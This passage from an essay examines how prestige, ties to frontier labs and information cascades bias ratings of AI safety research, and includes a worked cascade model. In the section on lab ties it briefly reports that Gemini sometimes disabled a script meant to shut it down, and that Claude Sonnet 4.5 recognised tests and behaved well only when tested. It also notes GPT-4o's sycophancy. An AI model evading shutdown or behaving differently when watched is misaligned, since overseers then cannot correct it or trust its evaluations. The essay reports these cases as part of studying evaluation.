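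Those gaps passed the study's standard statistical tests but failed a stricter one. The researchers randomly shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. For the 2019–2025 papers combined, about 27% of shuffles did, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For ICLR 2026, which they had set aside in advance as a fresh test, the gap was 2.8 points, and only 3.3% of shuffles produced one as large. The 2026 result is therefore the study's best evidence, but it comes from a single year.

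Ibrahim and colleagues also found that in the earlier data the gap was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint and 0.2 points among those without. One would expect this difference if area chairs respond to names, but the comparison was not one of the study's main planned tests. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers changed the cut-off to compare the top 10 institutions with everyone else.

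The researchers then tested whether area chairs were using names as evidence of quality or giving unearned credit. If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should later do better than accepted papers by prestigious authors with the same scores. The researchers found no such pattern in citations or measures of novelty, and accepted papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations. This is consistent with area chairs using prestige as a reasonably accurate guide to quality. But prestige also attracts citations for reasons other than quality. Although the researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations, some of this advantage may remain and hide a higher standard for less prestigious authors.

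Neither study can fully separate fame from quality, because authors choose whether to post a preprint. If famous laboratories posted only their best papers early while little-known groups posted everything, prestige would correlate more strongly with high ratings among open papers, even if no reviewer looked up a name. Authors of open papers did come from more prestigious institutions, with an average university rank of 343, compared with 427 for blind papers. Comparing papers with equal scores doesn't solve the problem, because an area chair also reads the paper and the authors' reply to reviewers, and may see merits that the scores don't reflect.

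For this reason Zhao and colleagues call their gap an upper bound on the effect of reputation. That may be too strong, because many reviewers of "open" papers probably never saw the preprint, and including them lowers the average effect below the effect on a reviewer who knew the name. Both studies use the ICLR 2026 papers, so their agreement about that year is not independent confirmation.

### AI reviewers and stated reputations

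A researcher can have an AI model rate the same manuscript thousands of times under different names, and the model retains nothing from one request to the next. Zhao and colleagues gave 600 of the ICLR papers to five models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model rated each paper four times, once with no author line and once each with an author of low, middling and high reputation. The low-reputation version described "a less established researcher" with few publications, and the high-reputation version described a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

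All five models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author had a high reputation. Claude Opus 5's ratings rose by 0.5 points. These gaps are larger than those in the human ratings, but the conditions were different. The models could not miss the author's reputation, whereas a human reviewer had to come across a preprint and recognise a name to learn it.

The researchers also varied how much of each paper the models were given. The gap fell from 0.39 points with the abstract alone to 0.32 with the introduction added, and stayed at 0.32 with the full main text. If the models used reputation only to fill in what they couldn't judge, the gap should have kept shrinking. This suggests some of the gap was unearned credit, unless the models gained little from the extra pages. The size of the gap is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an average of 0.18 for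 what appears to be the same abstract-and-introduction setting.

Howell and colleagues ran an earlier and larger audit, collecting 402,500 responses from one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They took ten articles from the scientific journal PNAS and replaced the authors' details with invented names and one of four real affiliations. The affiliations were Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The researchers first had to reword the titles and abstracts, because the model had correctly identified who had written six of the ten papers.

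Naming one of the less prestigious universities on a paper lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. It also raised the share of reviews advising rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. All ten papers had already passed peer review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and a name might affect ratings of weaker papers more. Howell and colleagues also describe two other audits that found AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions. One covered more than 1,000 economics papers, and the other covered machine-learning papers rated by nine models.

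Because the text was identical across versions, the experiment by Howell and colleagues proves that the affiliation changed the score, but not that the model gave it too much weight. They argue that the result must be bias because the affiliation carried no information about the paper. But the model had no information showing that the versions were identical. A rater who sees one manuscript and can't verify all of it may sensibly treat a Harvard address as weak evidence, even if the experimenter knows the address is invented.

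These audits are directly relevant to a funder who uses an AI model to screen proposals, but they are weak evidence about human grantmakers, who may weigh a name differently.

### From papers to organisations

None of these studies asked anyone to rate a whole organisation, and their convincing design is hard to copy at that level. An experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing the paper, but replacing Tern's founder would make Tern a different organisation. Tern's name also reminds raters of everything they have heard about it, and raters who know the field would probably recognise Tern from any useful description of its work. Hiding names is more practical for a single report or plan.

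The founder's record is also better evidence about an organisation than about a paper, because a reviewer can read the finished paper, while a grant pays mostly for work that doesn't exist yet. Little of an AI safety organisation's work is open to inspection, so w is low, and a rater who uses the name only as evidence should let it move the score further than a reviewer of a paper would. This also makes unearned credit harder to detect, since a generous score for a famous founder might be a sensible guess.

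Personal ties may add to the effect. Huber and colleagues thought it unlikely that many of their reviewers knew Smith, and none could win his favour, because he never learned who wrote which report. AI safety raters, however, often know the founder and may later want a job or a collaboration.

The effect on who agrees to rate probably also carries over. In the podcast host's survey, with its half-hour rule, the people who rated an obscure newsletter had presumably found it promising, much as some researchers agreed to review a paper by the unknown Inoua. A famous resource also draws people who try it because many others have. The obscure newsletter may then get the higher average even if the same people would have preferred the famous one after trying both.

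These studies are better evidence of the effect's direction in AI safety than of its size. The rejection rate was 42 percentage points lower under Smith's name than under Inoua's, while the ICLR ratings suggest an effect of a fifth of a point or less on a ten-point scale. AI safety is a small field, so nearly every rater will recognise a well-known founder's name, which was not true of the names on the preprints, but a founder has less prestige than a Nobel laureate. The studies don't show where between those two results the effect on a rating of an AI safety organisation would fall.

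## Ties to frontier labs and the dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Ben gave the invented Tern Research an 8 because its founder used to work at a frontier lab. A project can also be tied to a lab through collaboration with its employees, a shared funder or staff whose close friends work there. These ties can improve the work, but they can also bias the people who rate it.

### What a lab tie can tell a rater

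One benefit of ties to a frontier lab is access to models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, lists frontier models, their training data and plenty of computing power among the advantages of working at the company. It also partly attributes the success of a five-person Anthropic group, led by Jack Lindsey, to being among the first to look inside new models.

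But some lab employees have little more access than academics do, according to Transformer, and many projects don't need it. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, described one such project to Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Gemini had sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it complied. Nanda said that anyone could do this kind of research with an open model. So a rater should ask what access a project has and whether it needs that access, since neither can be learned from the founder's CV.

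Lab employees may also know about unpublished results. Google DeepMind's team searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour, which outsiders could not do. Someone who has seen such records may know that a method has already failed. Outsiders may see an unrepresentative selection of a lab's findings. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts concern only one company, but they suggest that a lab's public results may look more favourable than its full results.

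Finally, a tie to a lab can help a finding get used. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's group partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Outside researchers with the same idea would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to try it before release.

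### How a tie can distort a rating

Borrowed prestige is the best documented of these distortions, though the evidence comes from other fields. At the web-search conference, showing reviewers the authors' names roughly doubled the odds of a favourable review for papers from top companies. An AI safety project whose founder worked at Anthropic may get a similar advantage, but nobody knows how large.

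A more speculative explanation is that raters hope to work at the labs. Transformer estimates that the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for research that the company favours and mentions its open jobs in that field. A young researcher who publicly gives that research a low rating is criticising a possible employer. This creates a motive for bias, but doesn't show that anyone has changed a rating because of it.

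Ties through funders are easier to document. According to one critic of Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two wealthy supporters of AI safety, invested in an early funding round. The critic also says that Holden Karnofsky, who had advised on large philanthropic grants and is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, advised Moskovitz to invest. Researchers who depend on grants from people in this circle might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. These ties suggest a possible conflict of interest but don't show that it affects ratings.

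Some testimony suggests that people hold back criticism. The former OpenAI employee said that the review process affected which projects people were willing to start, and requested anonymity for fear of professional retaliation. The evidence from outside the labs is thinner. In *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted feeling "some implicit social pressure" to make his field sound tidy and somewhat optimistic in a talk, although he thought the whole project might be doomed. That pressure came from speaking to a mixed audience, and he didn't mention fear of a lab.

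### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers that its developers can see but mostly can't interpret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked at Google and OpenAI, was one of the first to attempt this systematically. 80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

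Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the pursuit of mechanistic interpretability was a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. They argue that AI models are also complex systems, best understood through large-scale patterns. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of it, probably including the unusual cases in which the model is most likely to do something dangerous.

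They also describe a series of disappointments. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of a language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind group spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

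These arguments concern whether the research deserves a high rating. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a separate claim about why it has received so much attention. They say its track record should determine how much attention it gets, not mainly "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". This implies that those sentiments explain the attention, but the article gives no grant records or testimony to support that. It also offers another explanation, that mathematically inclined researchers like the idea of a complete, orderly account.

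Hendrycks also has a professional interest in the dispute, because he helped develop representation engineering, the approach the article recommends. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons. His interest is no reason to dismiss his arguments, but he isn't a neutral observer when he rates the competing approach.

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, then urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". His example was Olah, whom he called a close friend of the inner circle. He wrote that the approach had dominated for years and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He later added that he was surprised by how many people disagreed, and asked them to mark which parts they disputed.

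One reader thought the criticism was valid but applied to society in general, and said that admiring heroes could be healthy. Another replied that a few people have far more impact than others and that the community was right to recognise this, but agreed that it overvalued theory and curiosity compared with simple methods that work. The first reader then distinguished causing a change from becoming famous for one that would have happened anyway.

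The disagreement is little evidence for or against Hendrycks's explanation, because readers could have been objecting to the remark about worship, the description of Olah or the claim that anyone could have foreseen the result. Most of them also belonged to the community he was criticising.

### What supporters had seen in the research

Amodei's essay gives reasons for optimism that a rater can examine without trusting him. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. It found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced how a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated "Texas" and then "Austin".

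In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei concluded that researchers would probably have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

The bridge experiment is good evidence that at least some features affect behaviour, but much weaker evidence that researchers can find all the important ones. Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. He also has a commercial interest in interpretability, which he hoped would give Anthropic an advantage with customers who need explanations for decisions.

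Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher outside the frontier labs, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argued that biologists study systems that should be harder to understand than neural networks, which people built and can inspect. He also listed cases in which studying a model's workings had led to better models.

On safety, however, Potts wrote that he still had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, mechanistic analysis played no part. Potts wrote this for a meeting that Anthropic had helped to organise, so that tie did not stop him from criticising the research. He was also enthusiastic about the science without crediting it for safety, contrary to what a halo effect would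 predict.

Google DeepMind's team doesn't count the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests as mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers who ran them changed the model's internal activity without explaining it in any depth. The tests might otherwise seem to be the success story he wanted, so a rater's verdict on the field depends partly on what they include in it.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

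On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) that it would do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott open their article by saying that the company had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability that month, which overstates the decision because the team planned to continue with other interpretability research. Over about a year, the team also moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer AI models, and it announced this broader change around the start of December.

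The March decision followed a practical test of how well sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that weren't in the training examples. The researchers compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature failed even on the training examples. One using about 20 features learned those examples but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

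Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match several apparent successes. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so a rater shouldn't treat the findings as fully independent.

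In his July interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he used to see a low chance that the research would be an incredibly big deal, but now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". The accompanying summary describes the field as probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though still in need of people. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) again argued for judging research by its results on concrete tasks.

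In the December post, the team anticipates the suspicion that it wanted to prove itself useful to Google. It answers that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the labs had made similar arguments. The second answer is more useful to a rater, because the first is the team's own account of its independence, and Nisbett and Wilson's students sincerely denied being influenced when they had been.

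The evidence remained mixed after the change. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had not yet interpreted. If models this small are still hard to interpret, a complete explanation of a frontier model is probably a long way off, but partial explanations may still be possible. One reader of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article described an experiment on a small language model in which removing individual features mostly had little effect, but removing some groups of features had two to seven times the effect of removing the best single one. This suggests the method may find something useful even when single features have little effect, though this is one researcher's account of their own work.

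### Did researchers defer to Anthropic?

Deference is one of several possible reasons for the field's popularity. Amodei's examples show that the research had promise. He also noted that people could do much of it without huge computing resources, which made it practical for students and independent researchers. Good teaching probably helped. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk research, introduced Nanda as someone producing resources to build the field.

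Others may have joined because they saw no better option. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, thought this was the main reason so many people worked on interpretability. Academic incentives may have contributed too. Transformer quotes a joke from a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

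Researchers can also overrate a method without deferring to anyone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers, who had "really wanted" sparse autoencoders to win, found a strong, simple method for comparison. Google DeepMind's team admits to a similar preference for exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques.

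*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from universities, non-profits and companies, including MIT, Harvard, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. This breadth doesn't show whether they reached similar views separately or adopted the same famous researcher's view. Affiliations also change; according to a note, some of the work preceded a move to Anthropic.

The later change of mind also does not show that early ratings were deferential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deference and honest assessment are equally likely explanations for the early enthusiasm. If raters would change their minds after disappointing results 80% of the time under either explanation, the probability of deference stays at 50% after they do. But deferential raters might react more slowly because they wait for a leader to change first. If they would change their minds only 40% of the time, while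 honest raters would still do so 80% of the time, the probability of deference falls to about 33%.

The timing gives some evidence against deference in one team. Google DeepMind's researchers reduced their work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and Amodei urged other companies to invest more in interpretability in April. By July, Nanda thought that the field's most ambitious goal was probably out of reach, and in December his team announced that it had given up that goal. By then the team was clearly not just following Anthropic's leadership, but the timing doesn't show why it had taken up sparse autoencoders earlier. A team at a rival lab also has less reason to defer to Anthropic than a student who needs a grant.

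A project can also disappoint even if its rating was sound. One with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, but it may still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. Nanda had earlier seen a low chance of an enormous benefit, which allowed for failure. Hendrycks's claim that the outcome was foreseeable is a stronger objection to raters who had expected success.

The change could also produce deference, because Nanda is one of the field's best-known researchers and his team urged others to follow its new approach. Someone who lowered their rating in December because Nanda had changed his mind, without looking at the experiments, was deferring as much as someone who had raised it because of Olah.

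Dated ratings from before and after the announcements would be the most useful records for separating these explanations. Smith and colleagues published new experiments in March, while Amodei's April essay mostly interpreted existing results. Raters who followed the evidence should therefore have changed their scores more after March, and those who deferred to Anthropic's leadership more after April. Raters would also have to say whether they had read the experiments, because the March report came from a prominent team and could have attracted deference itself.

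Hendrycks's claim about funders could be tested with grantmakers' files. If mechanistic interpretability accounted for 40% of applications and, among similarly promising proposals, 40% of grants, its popularity probably began with the applicants. If funders chose it much more often than equally promising alternatives, and their notes cited Olah or Anthropic instead of results, his explanation would be much more plausible. Applicants' reasons for choosing the field, recorded when they applied, would show whether its promise, its teaching or its leaders had drawn them.

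Google DeepMind's team thanks Rohin Shah for being right about many of its new conclusions long before the team was. Dated notes of early disagreements like this could show whether colleagues weighed the objections or ignored them because someone more famous disagreed.

### Trust in Anthropic's founders

The critic who described Anthropic's investors similarly argues that the AI safety community trusted the company's founders too readily and failed to judge the company by what it did. The founders had left OpenAI after a dispute with the executives and said they would put safety first. Prominent members of the community encouraged engineers to join them, and wealthy supporters invested.

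The record of Anthropic's founders gave some reason for caution. Several had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most had co-written a 2020 paper on how AI performance improves with more data, more computing power and larger models. The critic argues that this work sped up the race that Anthropic said it wanted to make safer. In 2023, a leaked presentation to investors described plans for a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. The plans surprised the critic, who had expected Anthropic to hold back.

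That expectation was partly an impression, though, and the critic concedes that Anthropic's later releases were not major advances beyond the state of the art, so one could argue that the company had kept its original commitments. The critic also describes the essay as one-sided and gives little or no weight to Anthropic's technical safety research, which supporters would consider central.

Supporters also made arguments that didn't depend on trust. Amodei says that people can steer AI progress but not stop it, and that a careful company can push competitors to raise their standards. Paul Christiano, who had worked with the founders at OpenAI, argued that slower early development would have allowed computing hardware to accumulate, making a sudden, disruptive jump more likely later. The critic replies that competitors didn't invest heavily until after ChatGPT, so the founders' earlier work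 made a difference, and that using more hardware encourages manufacturers to produce more.

The critic also objected that 80,000 Hours still recommended jobs at Anthropic. Another researcher pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board listed Anthropic positions only if they were at least vaguely related to safety. The critic accepted the correction but warned that Anthropic could later move those employees to other work.

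The merit of these arguments doesn't depend on who makes them, so a supporter who had examined them was not simply deferring. Anthropic was also too new in 2021 to have much of a record, and its founders' past was some of the best evidence available. Relying on it was reasonable if supporters considered the work on GPT-3 as well as the founders' stated concern for safety, but it was a halo effect if that concern alone convinced them that the company would be well governed. Notes from the time could show what supporters had considered and what conduct would have made them withdraw their support.

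## Information cascades: how later raters come to ignore their own evidence

Chloe dropped her score of 4 for the invented Tern Research because a famous researcher had praised it. Raters can also ignore their own evidence when nobody involved is famous and all of them are equally well informed. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens when people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Even if everyone reasons correctly, they soon reach an information cascade, a point at which each person does best to copy the others, whatever their own evidence suggests.

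The theory applies to any such sequence of choices, and the experiments that test it mostly use coloured balls. Nobody appears to have documented a strict information cascade in ratings of AI safety work, so all of this section's claims about how such ratings would behave are extrapolated from other settings.

### Why the third rater ignores their own signal

Suppose several grantmakers decide in turn whether Tern is a good project or a bad one. Before anyone investigates, the two are equally likely. Each grantmaker then studies Tern alone and gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right with probability p = 0.7. Their errors are independent. Each announces "good" or "bad", and later grantmakers see the verdicts but not the reasons. Each wants only to be right and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

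The first grantmaker has only their own signal, so their verdict reveals it. If that verdict is "good", a second grantmaker with a favourable signal also says "good". If the second signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and the second grantmaker tosses a coin. A second "good" is weaker evidence than the first because it may have come from the coin toss.

Now the third grantmaker, who has seen two "good" verdicts, gets an unfavourable signal. A good project produces a favourable first signal 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. After a first "good", the second verdict is also "good" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the project is good, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is bad. The third grantmaker multiplies the three pieces of evidence:

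odds that Tern is good = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.31

The unfavourable signal exactly cancels the first verdict, but the second verdict is still weak evidence that Tern is good. The third grantmaker therefore puts the probability that Tern is good at 57% and says "good". With a favourable signal, they would have put it at 88% and also said "good".

The fourth grantmaker can work out that the third would have said "good" either way. The third verdict therefore contains no information, and the fourth and every later grantmaker are in the same position as the third. An outsider who sees 500 favourable verdicts in a row should think Tern is good with a probability of 75%, the same as if they had seen only two.

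Banerjee gives an example with 100 diners and two restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Then 99 of them get a private signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so the second diner falls back on the initial opinion and also picks A, as does everyone after them. If the second diner had followed their own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would the rest.

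It was sensible for the second diner to copy the first, but doing so hid the second diner's evidence from 98 other people. Banerjee calls this a herd externality. He found that before people knew their place in the line, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

### How often the group settles on the wrong verdict

Suppose that Tern really is good. The first two grantmakers both say "good" with probability p(p + 1)/2, which is 0.595 when p is 0.7. They both say "bad" with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.195. They disagree with probability p(1 − p), or 0.21, in which case their verdicts cancel and the third grantmaker starts afresh. Allowing for any number of fresh starts, Bikhchandani and colleagues get:

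probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

With p = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or 75%, so the group settles on the wrong verdict 25% of the time. After ten grantmakers the probability that no cascade has begun is only 0.04%, so adding more grantmakers barely reduces the 25%. On average, only about two and a half grantmakers use their own evidence. If 101 of them had judged Tern separately and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about once in 77,000 cases.

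| Each rater's signal is right | One rater is wrong | A long cascade is wrong | A majority of three independent raters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

At every accuracy level in the table, a cascade of any length is slightly less reliable than three raters working independently.

A group can be less reliable if its best-informed rater goes first. Suppose the first grantmaker's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second grantmaker can't do better than copy the first, and neither can anyone after them, so the group is right 71% of the time. If the first grantmaker's signal is right only 69% of the time, the second trusts their own signal instead. More evidence then comes out before a cascade forms, and the group is right about 80% of the time.

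Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the best-informed person to go first in practice, because that person has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. In AI safety, a leading researcher who gives an early opinion could start a cascade even if they know only slightly more than everyone else.

### What the model assumes

The third grantmaker had to say "good" whether they were 57% or 88% sure. If they had published the percentage instead, the fourth grantmaker would have known which signal they had, and no evidence would have been lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's result that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally reach the right answer. Information cascades are therefore a greater danger with yes-or-no grant decisions than with careful scores out of 100. The danger with scores from 0 to 4, like those in the podcast host's survey, is somewhere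 in between.

Raters in the model also can't see each other's reasons. If grantmakers also published their signals, unfavourable ones would accumulate even while the verdict stayed "good", and a long enough run of them would reverse it. AI safety researchers often publish their reasons, as both sides did in the dispute over mechanistic interpretability. Someone who reads and weighs those arguments isn't in a strict information cascade, even if they end up agreeing with everyone before them.

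Grantmakers in the model act once each, in an order that everybody knows. Cascades can also form without a strict order, as long as enough people choose after seeing others' choices. Grantmakers can act on the number of "good" verdicts minus the number of "bad" ones, without knowing the whole history. A project's list of its funders is less useful because it omits the grantmakers who said no. A grantmaker who sees three names and forgets to ask about refusals will overestimate the support.

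Finally, the model assumes that the same project is good for everyone. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers let people differ in their tastes as well as their evidence, and found that under weak conditions the sequence of choices reveals the truth as the number of people grows. A grantmaker who generally dislikes projects like Tern's might fund it only after seeing strong favourable evidence, so their "good" would be informative even after a run of other "good" ratings. Disagreement about which kinds of safety work matter may therefore give the field some protection against cascades. But the result concerns very long sequences, and only a few dozen people make most of the field's large grants.

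### How a cascade breaks

A cascade among 500 grantmakers rests on the evidence of the few who gave verdicts before it began, so even weak new evidence can break it. Suppose that after two or more "good" verdicts someone publishes a finding against Tern, and that findings of this kind are right only 60% of the time. The probability that Tern is good falls from 75% to 67%, and the next grantmaker to get an unfavourable signal will put it at 47% and say "bad". Verdicts then depend on private signals again, so later grantmakers can learn from them. With these numbers, any public finding against Tern would break the cascade if findings of its kind are right more than about 57% of the time.

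Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. The chance rises to 86% if the public receives an average of one extra signal of the same quality over the whole sequence, and to 98% if it receives an average of ten.

A later rater with better information can also break a cascade. In the Tern example, a grantmaker whose signal is right 80% of the time would follow that signal no matter how many earlier verdicts contradicted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the least-informed people to choose first, although they doubt that this would happen unless someone arranged it.

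They describe a possible real case of a broken cascade in a New Mexico village, where farmers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers thought it tasted worse. They could find this out by eating the corn. AI safety funders have no comparable test of whether a project has reduced the risk, so evidence that would break a mistaken cascade is harder to get.

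Evidence that could correct a mistaken cascade is scarcer after a run of refusals than after a run of grants. A project that receives undeserved grants at least produces work that people can criticise, while one that every funder turns down may produce nothing that would change the funders' minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a referee who learns that two journals have rejected a paper has some reason to reject it too. A grantmaker who learns that other funders have refused a project is in the same position.

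### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with sequences of six people whose signals were right two-thirds of the time. Unbroken cascades formed in 64% of the 45 sequences, though the theory predicts them in well over 90%. Participants whose own signal contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and Holt thought their results supported the theory. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether people joined cascades for the reasons the theory gives, and found that the rule of following one's own signal explained their choices much better.

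Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used sequences of 20 and 40 people. A die roll determined which of two urns the group would use. In the easier version, one urn held six blue balls and three red ones, and the other held three blue and six red. In the harder version, the split was five to four. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball and then guessed the urn, and everyone could see every guess. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

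Few cascades lasted. In the working version of the paper, Goeree and colleagues report unbroken cascades in 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and in 8 of 116 sequences of 40. When someone broke a cascade, their own signal had contradicted it 84% of the time, so the break was useful evidence for those who came next. After a break, more than 21% of wrong cascades gave way to a correct one, and less than 6% of correct cascades gave way to a wrong one. Groups therefore tended to improve, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again around the wrong answer.

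Cascades broke much less often when signals were more accurate. In one extra session where signals were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences ended in an unbroken cascade. AI safety raters probably have weaker evidence than that about most projects, so their cascades would be more likely to start out wrong but also more likely to break.

The experiments also affect the figure of 25% for wrong cascades. People whose signal and observations cancelled out mostly didn't toss a coin; about 85% of them followed their own signal. If b is the share who do so, Goeree and colleagues' formula for the probability of a correct cascade is:

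p(1 − b(1 − p)) / (1 − 2bp(1 − p))

Suppose each rater's own signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, and a rater whose signal conflicts with equally strong evidence from earlier verdicts follows their own signal with probability b. The chance of a wrong cascade is 25% when b is 0.5, 19% when b is 0.85, and 15.5% when everyone follows their own signal in such ties. Even a small tendency to trust one's own evidence in a tie makes the later verdicts more informative.

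Participants stuck with their own signals more often than was good for them. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 cascade experiments and picked out the situations in which copying others was the better choice. In those situations, people earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker estimated that the average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. To be right as often as possible, they should have abandoned it whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right.

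Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the results. Participants knew the true accuracy, so chance errors in the estimates could make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Using the true values and largely the same data, they found that people copied others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought in these cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss earns 77% as much as the best choice when that choice is right 65% of the time. In both analyses, people copied others too little.

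Laboratory participants who copy others are following anonymous strangers with evidence no better than their own, whereas AI safety raters usually know who gave the earlier verdicts. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants to test what predicted how much people relied on advice. Only information suggesting that the adviser was good had an independent effect. So a grantmaker who gives a stranger's verdict too little weight may still give a famous researcher's too much, and the urn experiments can't measure the size of that excess. Field experiments in which raters see real earlier scores come closer to measuring it.

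### Raters who count the same evidence twice

Rational raters who publish exact probabilities don't get stuck in a cascade, because each can work out what all the earlier ones saw. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) showed that even when raters publish exact probabilities, less careful ones can do worse than they would in a cascade. They assume that every earlier rater relied only on private evidence, so they count raters who were also copying as independent sources.

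Suppose six naive grantmakers rate Tern one after another, again with signals that are right 70% of the time. The first two signals are favourable and the next four are unfavourable. Each grantmaker counts their own signal as +1 if it is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, adds it to all the totals published so far, and publishes the result as their own total.

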